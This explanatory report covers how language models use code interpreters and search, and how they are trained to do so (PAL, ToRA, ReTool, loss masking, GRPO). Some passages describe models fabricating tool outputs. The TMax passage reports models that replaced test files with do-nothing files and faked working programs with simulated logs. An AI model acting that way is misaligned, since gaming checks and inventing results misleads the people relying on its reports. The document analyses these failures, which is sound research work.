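# Tool-integrated reasoning in language models: code execution, search and the reliability of the traces

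## How a language model uses a tool

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model solves a problem in text that alternates with calls to outside programs and the results of those calls. Most research concerns two kinds of program. A code interpreter runs the model's Python code in a sealed-off environment and returns the printed output or the error. A retriever selects documents or passages in response to a query, as a web search engine does. Researchers began to combine models with such programs around 2021. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists among the early systems WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence, and LaMDA, a dialogue model with a calculator and a translator. Today the method is standard in chat assistants and programming agents.

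Each attempt at a problem leaves a trace, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, its requests to tools, the results and the final answer. Someone who checks an answer by reading the trace assumes that the tools ran and that the answer follows from what they returned. Either assumption can be false, and understanding how requires knowing what the model does and what the software around it does.

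### The model on its own

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a long number is usually several. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this step, called next-token prediction, produces every answer. The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

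A model does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. These steps are called the chain of thought. Once the model has written down a subtotal, for example, it can use that subtotal in every later step.

Arithmetic still suits language models poorly. A calculator applies a fixed procedure to the digits, whereas a model generates the digits of a product by likelihood, as it does the words of a sentence. Large models get short sums right nearly every time, but a long calculation has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a fifty-step calculation is right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A wrong digit looks no different from a right one, and later steps build on it. In the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*,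 Lambert gives the example of printing π to fifty digits. A model can recite the digits from its parameters (the numbers fixed by training), but it may get some wrong. It can instead write a dozen lines of Python that compute π from a known series, and the interpreter then produces the digits. The program can also contain a mistake, but a reader can inspect it and run it again.

A model alone has no source for facts more recent than its training data, because its parameters do not change after training. Lambert's example is the question of who is president today, which one search can answer.

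How much a tool adds therefore depends on the task. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.81 on grade-school word problems, 0.12 on olympiad-style mathematics and 0.08 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The easy problems are almost useless for measuring what a tool adds, because the model solves most of them without one, so Li and colleagues kept only the 500 hardest items from each of three large question-answering and arithmetic sets. When they compared models with and without tools, the gains were more consistent on search-heavy tasks.

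### The loop

The software around the model is the harness. It detects requests for tools, runs them and inserts the results. Lambert describes the sequence of events, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The harness puts a description of each tool into the prompt: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model generates text. If that text includes a tool call, a request in the agreed format, it ends with a marker that closes the request.
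3. The harness recognizes the call and stops generation there.
4. The harness runs the code or the search and adds the output, the tool return, to the end of the sequence.
5. The harness starts the model again on the longer sequence. When the model produces text with no call in it, the harness passes that text to the user as the answer.

The model has no connection to the interpreter or the search engine at any point. It produces tokens, and the harness does everything else.

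The model could therefore write the return itself. After the last character of a tool call, it computes probabilities for the next token as it does everywhere else. Its training data contain many documents in which a command is followed by its output, so a plausible-looking output is a likely continuation. Training can make a model tend to stop at the end of a call, but the harness enforces the stop by halting generation at the closing marker and inserting the real return before the model continues. The harness can do this only for formal calls. If the model writes in ordinary prose that it ran some code and got 46.26, without ever opening a call, the harness has nothing to detect, and the user receives a fabricated tool result.

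A short example shows the parts. Suppose a user asks what it would cost to send 3,718,250 tokens to Claude Fable 5.2 and get 412,900 back, and the harness offers a search tool and a Python interpreter. The trace might read:

| Line | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, reasoning | The price may have changed recently, so I should look it up. |
| 2 | Model, tool call | search("Claude Fable 5.2 price per million tokens") |
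| 3 | Search tool, inserted by the harness | $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens |
| 4 | Model, reasoning | Multiply each count by its price, add, and divide by a million. |
| 5 | Model, tool call | python("print(round((3718250\*8 + 412900\*40)/1000000, 2))") |
| 6 | Code interpreter, inserted by the harness | 46.26 |
| 7 | Model, final answer | It would cost about $46.26. |

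The prices in line 3 are real and come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The previous model, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50, according to *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a guide to the release from the technology site Digital Matters. If the model had skipped the search and assumed the old prices, the interpreter would have calculated correctly from the wrong prices and returned 57.83. If the model had also written line 3 itself, using the old prices, a reader could not tell without the middle column, because the invented return would have the same form as a real one. The genuine return in line 6 would then make the invented one seem more credible.

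Real tool results are rarely this simple. A search may return several long pages that fill the context window and make the one useful sentence hard to find, so harnesses shorten the pages, summarize them or deliver them in parts.

### Ways of prompting for tool use

The oldest method needs no training. A developer puts a few worked examples into the prompt, each with a problem, a tool call, the tool's result and an answer, and the model continues the pattern on a new problem. In one variant, the examples are whole programs, and the interpreter's output is the answer.

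ReAct, which Yao and colleagues first posted in October 2022, is the best-known pattern of this kind. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search. The harness returns the tool's output as an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. In the trace above, lines 1 and 4 are thoughts, lines 2 and 5 are actions, and lines 3 and 6 are observations. Lambert recounts that chain of thought and tool calls belonged to separate literatures before ReAct put both into one stream of text. The model uses the thoughts to track its plan and handle surprises, and the observations give it facts to reason with. Because the worked examples in a ReAct prompt contain observations, a model that continues the pattern faithfully will also write observations, inventing the tool's output, unless the harness stops it at the word "Observation".

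In ReAct, the model must run again each time a tool returns a result. Other designs separate planning from execution. In ReWOO, which Hu and colleagues describe, the model sets out its plan first and the tools run afterward, which avoids much of the back-and-forth. More generally, Hu and colleagues find that prompting alone is flexible and easy to set up, but it is slow, uses many tokens, and is brittle on tasks with many steps.

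Native function calling has largely replaced these hand-made formats in commercial products. The application's developer declares each function in a schema, a formal description that gives the function's name and the name and type of every argument. A weather function, for instance, might require one argument, a location, given as text. The company that made the model has trained it to produce calls that fit such declarations, including declarations for functions that never appeared in training. Many systems also enforce the schema during generation by ruling out every token that would break it. This guarantees that the call is well formed, but its content can still be wrong, as when the model searches for the price of the wrong product.

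Function calling does not specify whether the model or the application decides to call a tool. Some interfaces let the application force a call. According to Digital Matters, Anthropic withdrew that option with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and a request that forces a tool call now returns an error. Whether a tool runs with Fable 5.1 therefore depends on what the model generates.

### Ways of training it

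Training adjusts the model's parameters to make some continuations more probable and others less. Developers have two main ways to train a model to use tools, and they usually apply one after the other.

The first is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The trainers collect example traces from people, a stronger model or a filtering procedure, and raise the probability of the tokens in them. They usually leave out the tokens of the tool returns, which the model did not write. Schick and colleagues built an early version, Toolformer, without collecting example traces from people. They prompted a model to insert possible calls to tools such as a calculator, a calendar or a search engine into ordinary text from its training data. They ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. For example,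 a calculator call just before a sum is kept because its result helps to predict the sum.

Imitation teaches the format quickly, but the examples are fixed, and a model that has only copied successful traces has had little practice in recovering from an error message or an empty search. Reinforcement learning provides that practice by having the model make many attempts at each problem with real tools. The trainers score the attempts, and an algorithm raises the probability of what the model wrote in the better ones. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to show the model when to search or what code to write. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.375. In one common scheme, the algorithm reinforces each successful attempt in proportion to 0.625,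 the amount by which it beat the average, and weakens each failed one in proportion to 0.375, the amount by which it fell short.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes two models that search the web and run Python in the middle of their reasoning. OpenAI trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. More training of this kind can lengthen the traces. Lambert reports that both the scores and the average number of steps per task rose for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, as its makers used more computation for reinforcement learning.

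An outcome reward gives a whole trace, which may run to a million tokens, a single score at the end. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so a useless search on the way to a right answer is rewarded as much as a useful one. Worse, a model may be able to cheat the check on the answer. In TMax, a 2026 project that trained models to work in a computer terminal with outcome rewards alone, Ivison and colleagues caught attempts in which a model replaced the test files with files that did nothing, and others in which it faked a working program with simulated logs. If nobody had noticed, these attempts would have been rewarded even though their traces misrepresented what happened.

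### What tools add at the end of 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is convenient for measuring how much tools help, because developers often report scores both with and without them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, presents the exam. Digital Matters reproduces figures from Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, against 65.6% for Fable 5.1. Those figures include no score without tools, so they do not show how much of the 74.2% the tools contributed. Scores of both kinds are available for some slightly older models. R&D World (2026) gathered pairs for several of them in June, and as of October LLM Reference's online catalogue *HLE With Tools* lists a pair for a DeepSeek model, taken from DeepSeek's documentation.

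| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | R&D World |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | R&D World |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | LLM Reference |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | R&D World |

Tools raise every model's score, and they raise the weaker models' scores more. For example, Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trails it by 0.2 points with them. We would expect this pattern if search mostly supplies information that a stronger model has already learned from its training data, but five models from three companies are weak evidence for a general rule.

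"With tools" also means something different in each row. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of Anthropic's test report, Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages and run code. It could use up to three million tokens per question, and its harness condensed the accumulated text every 50,000 tokens. Because the exam is public, a search can also turn up the answers, so Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. DeepSeek's documentation does not specify its tools.

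The harness alone can change a model's score a lot. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, in which the same model started at 3.8% in the Codex harness and at 34.6% in Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning inside Codex raised the Codex score to 26.4%. The same training inside Qwen Code, which the model could already handle, added 0.6 points.

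## PAL and ToRA: solving problems by writing programs

In November 2022, two groups of researchers proposed nearly the same remedy for the arithmetic errors of language models. The model writes its solution as a program, and a code interpreter does the calculation. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced program-aided language models in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) followed shortly afterwards with *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Earlier researchers had attached a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the model's chain of thought. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that a calculator raised the score of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, from 63.1% to 65.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the small gain to the rigid software that had to find and correct the calculations in the text. With program of thoughts, Codex reached 71.6%.

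### How PAL works and what it gained

A PAL prompt contains a few worked examples, each a problem followed by a program that solves it. The examples leave out the answers, because the model never has to produce one. Given a new problem, the model writes a program, the harness runs it once, and the output is the answer.

The variables in the examples have descriptive names such as "money_initial". The meaning of these names doesn't affect how Python runs the program, but it does affect how well the model solves the problems. When single letters replaced the names, the score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each letter raised the score to 69.0%.

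Gao and colleagues tested Codex on 13 tasks, and it scored higher with PAL than with chain of thought on all of them. Eight of the tasks were sets of school-level word problems. The gain was between 2.7 and 7.0 points on six of these sets, and the table gives the results for the other seven of the 13 tasks.

| Task | What the questions require | Chain of thought (%) | PAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems with several steps | 65.6 | 72.0 |
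| GSM-Hard | The same problems with a large number in each | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Colored Objects | Positions and colors of objects in a row | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Penguins | Facts from a small table | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Date | Calendar calculations | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Object Counting | Counting the items of one kind in a list | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeat Copy | Repeating words according to a rule | 68.8 | 90.6 |

Repeat Copy has only 32 questions, so the gap there is seven questions. The gain on GSM8K is modest, and it shrinks when the model makes 40 attempts at each question and its most common answer counts. PAL then scores 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%. The gap presumably narrows because random arithmetic errors seldom produce the same wrong answer, so they lose the vote.

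To separate the effect of the code from that of the interpreter, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state the result itself. The score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, barely above the 19.7% that Codex reached with no intermediate steps. This test puts the model at a slight disadvantage, since a program, unlike a chain of thought, contains no subtotals. Still, writing code without running it clearly brings no benefit here. PAL also needs a model that can program. Text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, scored 26.5% with chain of thought and only 8.6% with PAL.

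### Large numbers

Half of the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8. To make GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. One of the original questions asks what a buyer pays for a bag marked $140 with a 5% discount, and Codex, reasoning in text, correctly answered $133. In the hard version the bag costs $3,921,772.0722. Codex again reasoned that the buyer pays 95% of the price, and then wrote that 95% of $3,921,772.0722 is $3,730,654.0682. The right figure is $3,725,683.47, so the answer is almost $5,000 too high, although the method is correct. A program in the style of PAL uses the same method:

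```python
marked_price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
price_paid = marked_price * (1 - discount)
print(round(price_paid, 2))
```

The interpreter prints 3725683.47. The model only has to copy the price and choose the operations, which is about as easy with a long number as with a short one.

The slip is typical. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of text solutions by hand, and in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large number. Putting large numbers into the worked examples barely helped, raising chain-of-thought accuracy from 23.3% to 23.8%.

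The exact scores on GSM-Hard are less reliable, because most of its answer key came from PAL programs with the new numbers substituted. In *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked the first 50 questions that their own model got wrong and found 25 where the key was wrong because the substitution had not updated the program properly. Some questions had also become absurd, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. The key gives the raw result even where it is negative or fractional. A model answering in text may round such a number or drop the minus sign and be marked wrong, while a program prints the unaltered number. This favors PAL, but it would have to affect a very large share of the questions to explain a gap of 38 points.

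### What a program cannot repair

In another GSM8K problem, a box of 90 single-use contact lenses lasts Pete 45 days and costs $100 before a 10% discount. If he buys two boxes, how much does each pair of lenses cost? Two boxes cost $180 after the discount and contain 90 pairs, so a pair costs $2.00. Codex, answering in text, omitted the discount and counted the 180 lenses as 180 pairs, so it divided $200 by 180 and answered $1.11.

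The division is correct. If the model had put the same misreading into a program, as `2 * 100 / (2 * 90)`, Python would also have returned 1.11, and the trace would have contained a genuine tool output supporting a wrong answer.

Chen, Ma and colleagues measured how common such errors are by examining 198 wrong answers from Codex, which had written programs to answer questions about financial reports. In 47% the model had put the wrong values into the variables, in 33% it had set up the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Because an interpreter did the arithmetic, the errors that remained were in reading and reasoning.

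### ToRA: reading the output and continuing

PAL runs the program after the model has finished writing, so the model cannot react to an error message or a strange result. In *TORA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models to alternate between reasoning and code. The model writes reasoning r₁ and a program a₁, the harness inserts the program's output o₁, and the model continues from there, for up to three rounds. A whole trace has the form r₁a₁o₁r₂a₂o₂…rₙ, where rₙ contains the answer.

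One example in the ToRA paper asks for the spherical coordinates of the point (0, −3√3, 3), with the angle θ from 0 up to 2π. The program returns θ = −π/2, which PAL would have given as the answer. In ToRA's format, the model reads the program's output, identifies the angle as out of range, adds 2π and answers 3π/2.

Hardly any traces of this kind existed in 2023, so Gou and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, produce them. The questions came from the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. GPT-4 attempted each question once and solved 94.4% of those from GSM8K and 64.3% of those from MATH. It then made ten more attempts at each question it had failed, which raised the shares to 98.2% and 83.1%. Gou and colleagues discarded every trace with a wrong answer or a program that crashed, which left about 16,000.

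They also tried giving GPT-4 the human-written solutions as hints. GPT-4 tended to copy the hints and to ignore the interpreter's output where the two disagreed, so they dropped the idea.

The filter kept at least one trace for 97.7% of the easiest MATH problems but only 68.0% of the hardest, so the students learned from a smaller share of the hardest problems. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, criticize this general procedure because the surviving traces overrepresent problems the teacher finds easy.

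**Imitation learning.** Gou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on these traces. For a question q, training lowers the quantity

−Σᵢ log P(rᵢaᵢ | q, r₁a₁o₁…rᵢ₋₁aᵢ₋₁oᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the teacher's reasoning and code in every round. The outputs oᵢ appear only after the bar, since training leaves out the tool returns, a practice known as loss masking. Without it, training would also make the model better at writing plausible interpreter output of its own.

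Most questions in the collection had a single solution, although many problems can be solved in several ways. Gou and colleagues added variety with a method called output space shaping. The fine-tuned Code Llama models made 64 attempts at each training question, which yielded 233,000 distinct correct traces. Many of the wrong attempts went wrong only halfway, so the procedure cut a wrong trace off at each line in turn and had a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model finish it from there. This produced another 69,000 correct traces. Gou and colleagues then added up to four of the new traces per question to the original collection and trained the final models on the result.

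### Results on MATH

The 34-billion-parameter ToRA model solved 50.8% of the MATH test problems. GPT-4, its teacher model, solved 42.5% with chain of thought and 51.8% with PAL. With ToRA's format, GPT-4 solved 61.6%, almost 11 points more than the ToRA model.

Gou and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Model | Full method (%) | Without output space shaping (%) | Without written reasoning (%) |
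|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA-Code, 7 billion | 44.6 | 40.2 | 36.8 |
| ToRA-Code, 13 billion | 48.1 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| ToRA-Code, 34 billion | 50.8 | 47.4 | 41.9 |
| ToRA, 70 billion | 49.7 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The written reasoning matters most in precalculus, where the 34-billion-parameter model drops from 34.6% to 15.8% without it. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data and no shaping, Llama 2 models trained on the mixed format beat those trained on programs alone by 6.7 points and those trained on text alone by 29.0. The benefit of shaping is harder to interpret because shaping also increased the training set from 16,000 traces to 69,000. But at equal size, a set that included corrected traces did better than one with only the models' own successes, so the corrections seem to help.

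Repeated rounds contributed less than ToRA's design suggests. The models used the interpreter 1.02 times per problem on average, so they almost always wrote one program, read the output and answered. Most of the advantage over PAL's format probably comes from reasoning before writing the program and reading its output afterwards.

In a hand check of 100 failed traces, 38% had reasoning errors, 21% had misread diagrams, and 18% ended in syntax or runtime errors that the model could not fix. On a problem asking for the smallest multiple of 13 above 500, the program ran without error but returned 513 (500 + 13) instead of 507, and the model reported 513. In another trace, the interpreter returned an unsimplified formula, and the model answered 25, a number that appeared nowhere in the output. The correct answer was 87. Code can also merely confirm a conclusion that the model has already reached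 in prose, a problem covered in a later section.

These scores are now out of date. A later version of the program-of-thoughts paper reports 97.2% on GSM8K for GPT-4. By 2025, errors in the benchmark itself had become a practical concern. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the official answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems with those of OpenAI's o3, and the disagreements revealed 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions. Small models have improved as well. Gong and colleagues report 69.1% on MATH for a 7-billion-parameter model, against 44.6% for the ToRA model of that size. Qwen3-4B, as mentioned earlier, solves most grade-school problems without any tool, whereas the far larger Codex needed an interpreter to reach 72.0%.

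### The limits of imitation

Imitation teaches a model the format of tool calls, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with such training, claims that a student can at best become as good as its teacher. This is slightly too strong, because a filter keeps only the teacher's successes, so the student learns from examples that are better than the teacher's average attempt. A more basic problem is that the traces record when the teacher used a tool, and the student may need it at other times.

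*ToolVision* (2026) trained a student model on a teacher's traces to answer questions about images with visual tools, one of which finds an object and crops the image around it. The teacher, Qwen3.6-plus, could use the tools or answer directly. It could interpret the images well enough that it rarely needed the cropping tool, so its 4,257 successful traces contained almost no use of it, and the student hardly used it either. Checking that every answer is correct does not prevent this, because an entirely correct trace can still be a bad example for a weaker model. *MENTOR* (2025) adds that a teacher's correct traces may call tools in a poor order or more often than necessary.

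One remedy is to choose training examples that suit the student model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, started from training problems that each had a solution in text and the same solution with code. They showed the student model each version in turn as a worked example, measured how well it then answered 100 other questions, and used the two scores to decide which kind of solution to train on. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the average over six test sets was 45.0%, against 40.3% to 43.6% for three other ways of combining text and code. The gain was modest, and on MATH the best of the alternatives did slightly better.

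Another remedy is to start from the student's own attempts, as output space shaping partly did by correcting wrong traces. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) extends this by having the student propose each piece of the trace during training and the teacher accept or correct it. The student then practices in situations that its own decisions have produced, but the teacher still judges which steps are good. Reinforcement learning can replace that judgment with a check on the final answer. ReTool, covered in the next section, adds reinforcement learning after a first round of imitation.

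## ReTool: reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter

In ReTool, the model learns mostly from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, whereas ToRA's student models learned from GPT-4's attempts. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied ReTool to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They posted the work in April 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a year later.

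### Imitation first, then practice

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so Feng and colleagues began with imitation training, which they call a cold start. They collected long text solutions to mathematics problems, and human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 filtered out the bad ones. They then prompted a language model to rewrite the remaining solutions, replacing hand calculations with code and the code's output and leaving everything else unchanged, including failed attempts. They kept the rewritten traces that had the right format and a correct final answer.

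As described, neither check runs the code. The rewriting model is also prompted to supply the interpreter's results, so some of the "output" in these traces may be invented.

In the second stage, the model attempts problems with a live interpreter, and the harness returns error messages as well as successful output. Each attempt ends with an answer in a fixed format, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise. Feng and colleagues gave no extra reward for code that runs, because the model could collect it without solving the problem.

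### The objective and the loss mask

ReTool uses an algorithm from 2017 called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Training raises the quantity

J(θ) = E[ (1/Σₜ mₜ) · Σₜ mₜ · min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over questions and attempts, and t for the position of a token in the trace. Feng and colleagues describe the mask m only in words. The formula includes it in the way that Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, write it for a related algorithm. The other symbols have these meanings:

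- Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt went than expected. If it is positive, training makes the token more probable.
- ρₜ is the token's probability under the current parameters, divided by its probability when the model generated the attempt. It starts at 1 and moves as training changes the parameters.
- The clip function limits ρₜ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful attempt brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.
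- mₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the interpreter did.

As in ToRA's training, the mask keeps the model from learning to invent interpreter output. In reinforcement learning without the mask, if a program printed 400 and the attempt failed, training would also make that genuine output less probable. With the mask, the printed number stays in the context for the model to reason from, but the loss excludes it.

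Other developers give similar reasons for masking. *AgentMath* (2025) masks interpreter output during fine-tuning so that the model does not memorize it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, warns that training without a mask would reward memorizing a particular database's rows. *What Broke & Why* recommends building the mask piece by piece as the trace grows and having the training program check it, since masking mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. Search-R1 also masks retrieved text.

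The mask has a small measured effect on accuracy. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model scored 42.3% with the mask and 39.7% without it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They did not report how often either version invented output.

Two studies from 2026 found benefits in training a model to predict what its tools return. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added a term to the objective that rewards predicting terminal output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 2.70% to 5.17% (from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts). The new term has a weight of only 0.05 and does not depend on whether the attempt succeeded, so adding it differs from simply leaving out the mask. At a weight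 of 0.2, training could collapse into attempts with predictable, useless output.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) removed the mask during imitation but kept it during reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model then solved 7.2% of the same tasks instead of 5.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a single attempt, at 11.0% instead of 12.3%, but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts. Learning to predict a command's consequences evidently helps a model choose commands. A model that predicts output well could presumably also invent it convincingly, so this training makes it even more important that the harness stops generation at the end of each call.

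### A worked example with GRPO

PPO usually trains a second model to estimate the reward to expect at each point, and computes the advantages from those estimates. Many later projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead, which needs no second model. It compares each attempt with the average for the same question, as in the scheme described at the start of the report, and adds a division. The advantage of attempt i is

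Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

As an example, take a problem from Bai and colleagues: how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by both? The answer is 400. Four attempts might go as follows, with ReTool's rewards:

| Attempt | What the code printed and what the model did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
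| A | One program counts the numbers directly and prints 400 | 400 | 1 | +1 |
| B | One program prints 466 (divisible by 3 or 5), another prints 66 (divisible by both), and the model subtracts | 400 | 1 | +1 |
| C | A program prints 466, and the model forgets to exclude the numbers divisible by both | 466 | −1 | −1 |
| D | A program prints 466, and the model guesses 65 for the numbers divisible by both | 401 | −1 | −1 |

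The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 would have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 and give the same advantages. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each failure −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, so training problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

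Every token of reasoning, code and final answer receives +1 in A and B and −1 in C and D. The printed numbers receive nothing. The first program in D may be identical to the first program in B, but training reinforces it in B and suppresses it in D. Over many groups, such contradictions should mostly cancel out, but they add noise, which grows with the length of the trace.

### What ReTool gained

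Feng and colleagues tested ReTool on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 questions each, and averaged the results over 32 attempts per question. They also trained the same base model with text-only reinforcement learning, after a text-only cold start.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Cold start with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
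| Text-only reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| ReTool, both stages | 67.0 | 49.3 |

ReTool reached 67.0% accuracy after 400 training steps, while the text-only model needed 1,080 steps to reach 40.0%. The cold start with code, before any reinforcement learning, did about as well as the full text-only training. Steps are an imperfect measure of compute, since a step with code also requires running the programs, but this doesn't affect the difference in final accuracy. The next section covers whether an interpreter only makes the same reasoning more accurate or also makes new solutions possible.

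On two other tests, ReTool scored lower than a model of the same size without tools. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, it scored 93.1%, against the 94.3% that Feng and colleagues list for the other model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 58.7%, against 62.1%.

The model's behavior also changed during training. By the end, about 98% of its solutions contained code, and the code came earlier in the solution and was nearly five times as long. The solutions shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as short programs replaced long calculations. Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each piece of code helped solve the problem. The share that helped rose only from 86.2% to 89.2%, while the number of pieces rose from 471 to 5,010. The model therefore wrote about 11 times as many pieces that helped, but also about eight times as many that didn't.

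The ReTool paper also reports that the model learned to correct its own code. In one trace, a program crashed because it called a function named "greedy" that it had not defined. The model read the error message, wrote "Oops", and produced a version that included the function. Such corrections became more frequent early in training and then declined, presumably because fewer programs failed. This measure is rough because it counts words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one, which can show that the model announced a correction but not whether the correction worked.

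In nearly all of ReTool's correct answers, the last program ran without error. Bai and colleagues found that in their smaller model, the last program had crashed in 34.5% of correct answers, so the model reached those answers some other way. Every program had run without error in 36.0% of its wrong answers. Code that runs without error is therefore a weak sign of a correct answer, and the outcome reward does not directly make it a stronger one.

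### Why training over several rounds becomes unstable

Xue and colleagues found that training went smoothly when the model could write only one program per problem, but when it could write several, the parameter updates repeatedly became enormous and accuracy collapsed.

They trace the problem to the tool returns. Interpreter output differs from the text the model would have produced, and after reading it the model becomes less certain of what to write. It then samples more tokens with very low probability. These tokens enter the context, so the next round starts from even stranger text, and after three or four rounds the model may write nonsense. The loss mask does not help, because the model itself generated the improbable tokens.

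Improbable tokens cause trouble in the objective. When a token's probability rises, the clip function limits the token's effect in a successful attempt but not in a failed one. If a token had a probability of 0.0001 when the model wrote it and 0.001 after a few updates, then ρ, the ratio of the new probability to the old, is 10. With an advantage of −1 and ε at 0.2, the formula takes the smaller of −10 and −1.2, which is −10, so the token counts ten times as much as it would if its probability had not changed.

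The size of a token's update is also proportional to √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²), where P(c) is the probability of the token the model picked and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With two candidates, the expression is about 0.14 if the model picks a token with probability 0.9, and about 1.41, ten times as large, if it picks one with probability 0.001.

Credit assignment is also a problem, because an attempt that goes well for two rounds but fails in the fourth gets a reward of −1 for every round, including the good ones. The model then learns to avoid later rounds altogether.

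SimpleTIR's remedy is to exclude from training any attempt that contains a void turn, including the attempt's good early rounds. A void turn is one in which the model produces neither a complete program nor a final answer, typically because it leaves code half-finished or repeats itself endlessly. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B without a cold start, training with this filter reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, against 20.8% without it. Filtering out improbable tokens or tokens with a high ρ instead gave 23.3% and 26.3%. Ending an attempt at a void turn but still training on it gave 26.1%, which suggests that the unfair penalty accounts for much of the lower score.

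Xue and colleagues argue that skipping the cold start leaves the model freer to find its own methods. The 32-billion-parameter SimpleTIR model corrected errors in 38.0% of its correct solutions, compared with 25.8% for ReTool, as judged by another language model. But ReTool scored higher on AIME 2024, with 67.0% to SimpleTIR's 59.9%, and the two were level on AIME 2025.

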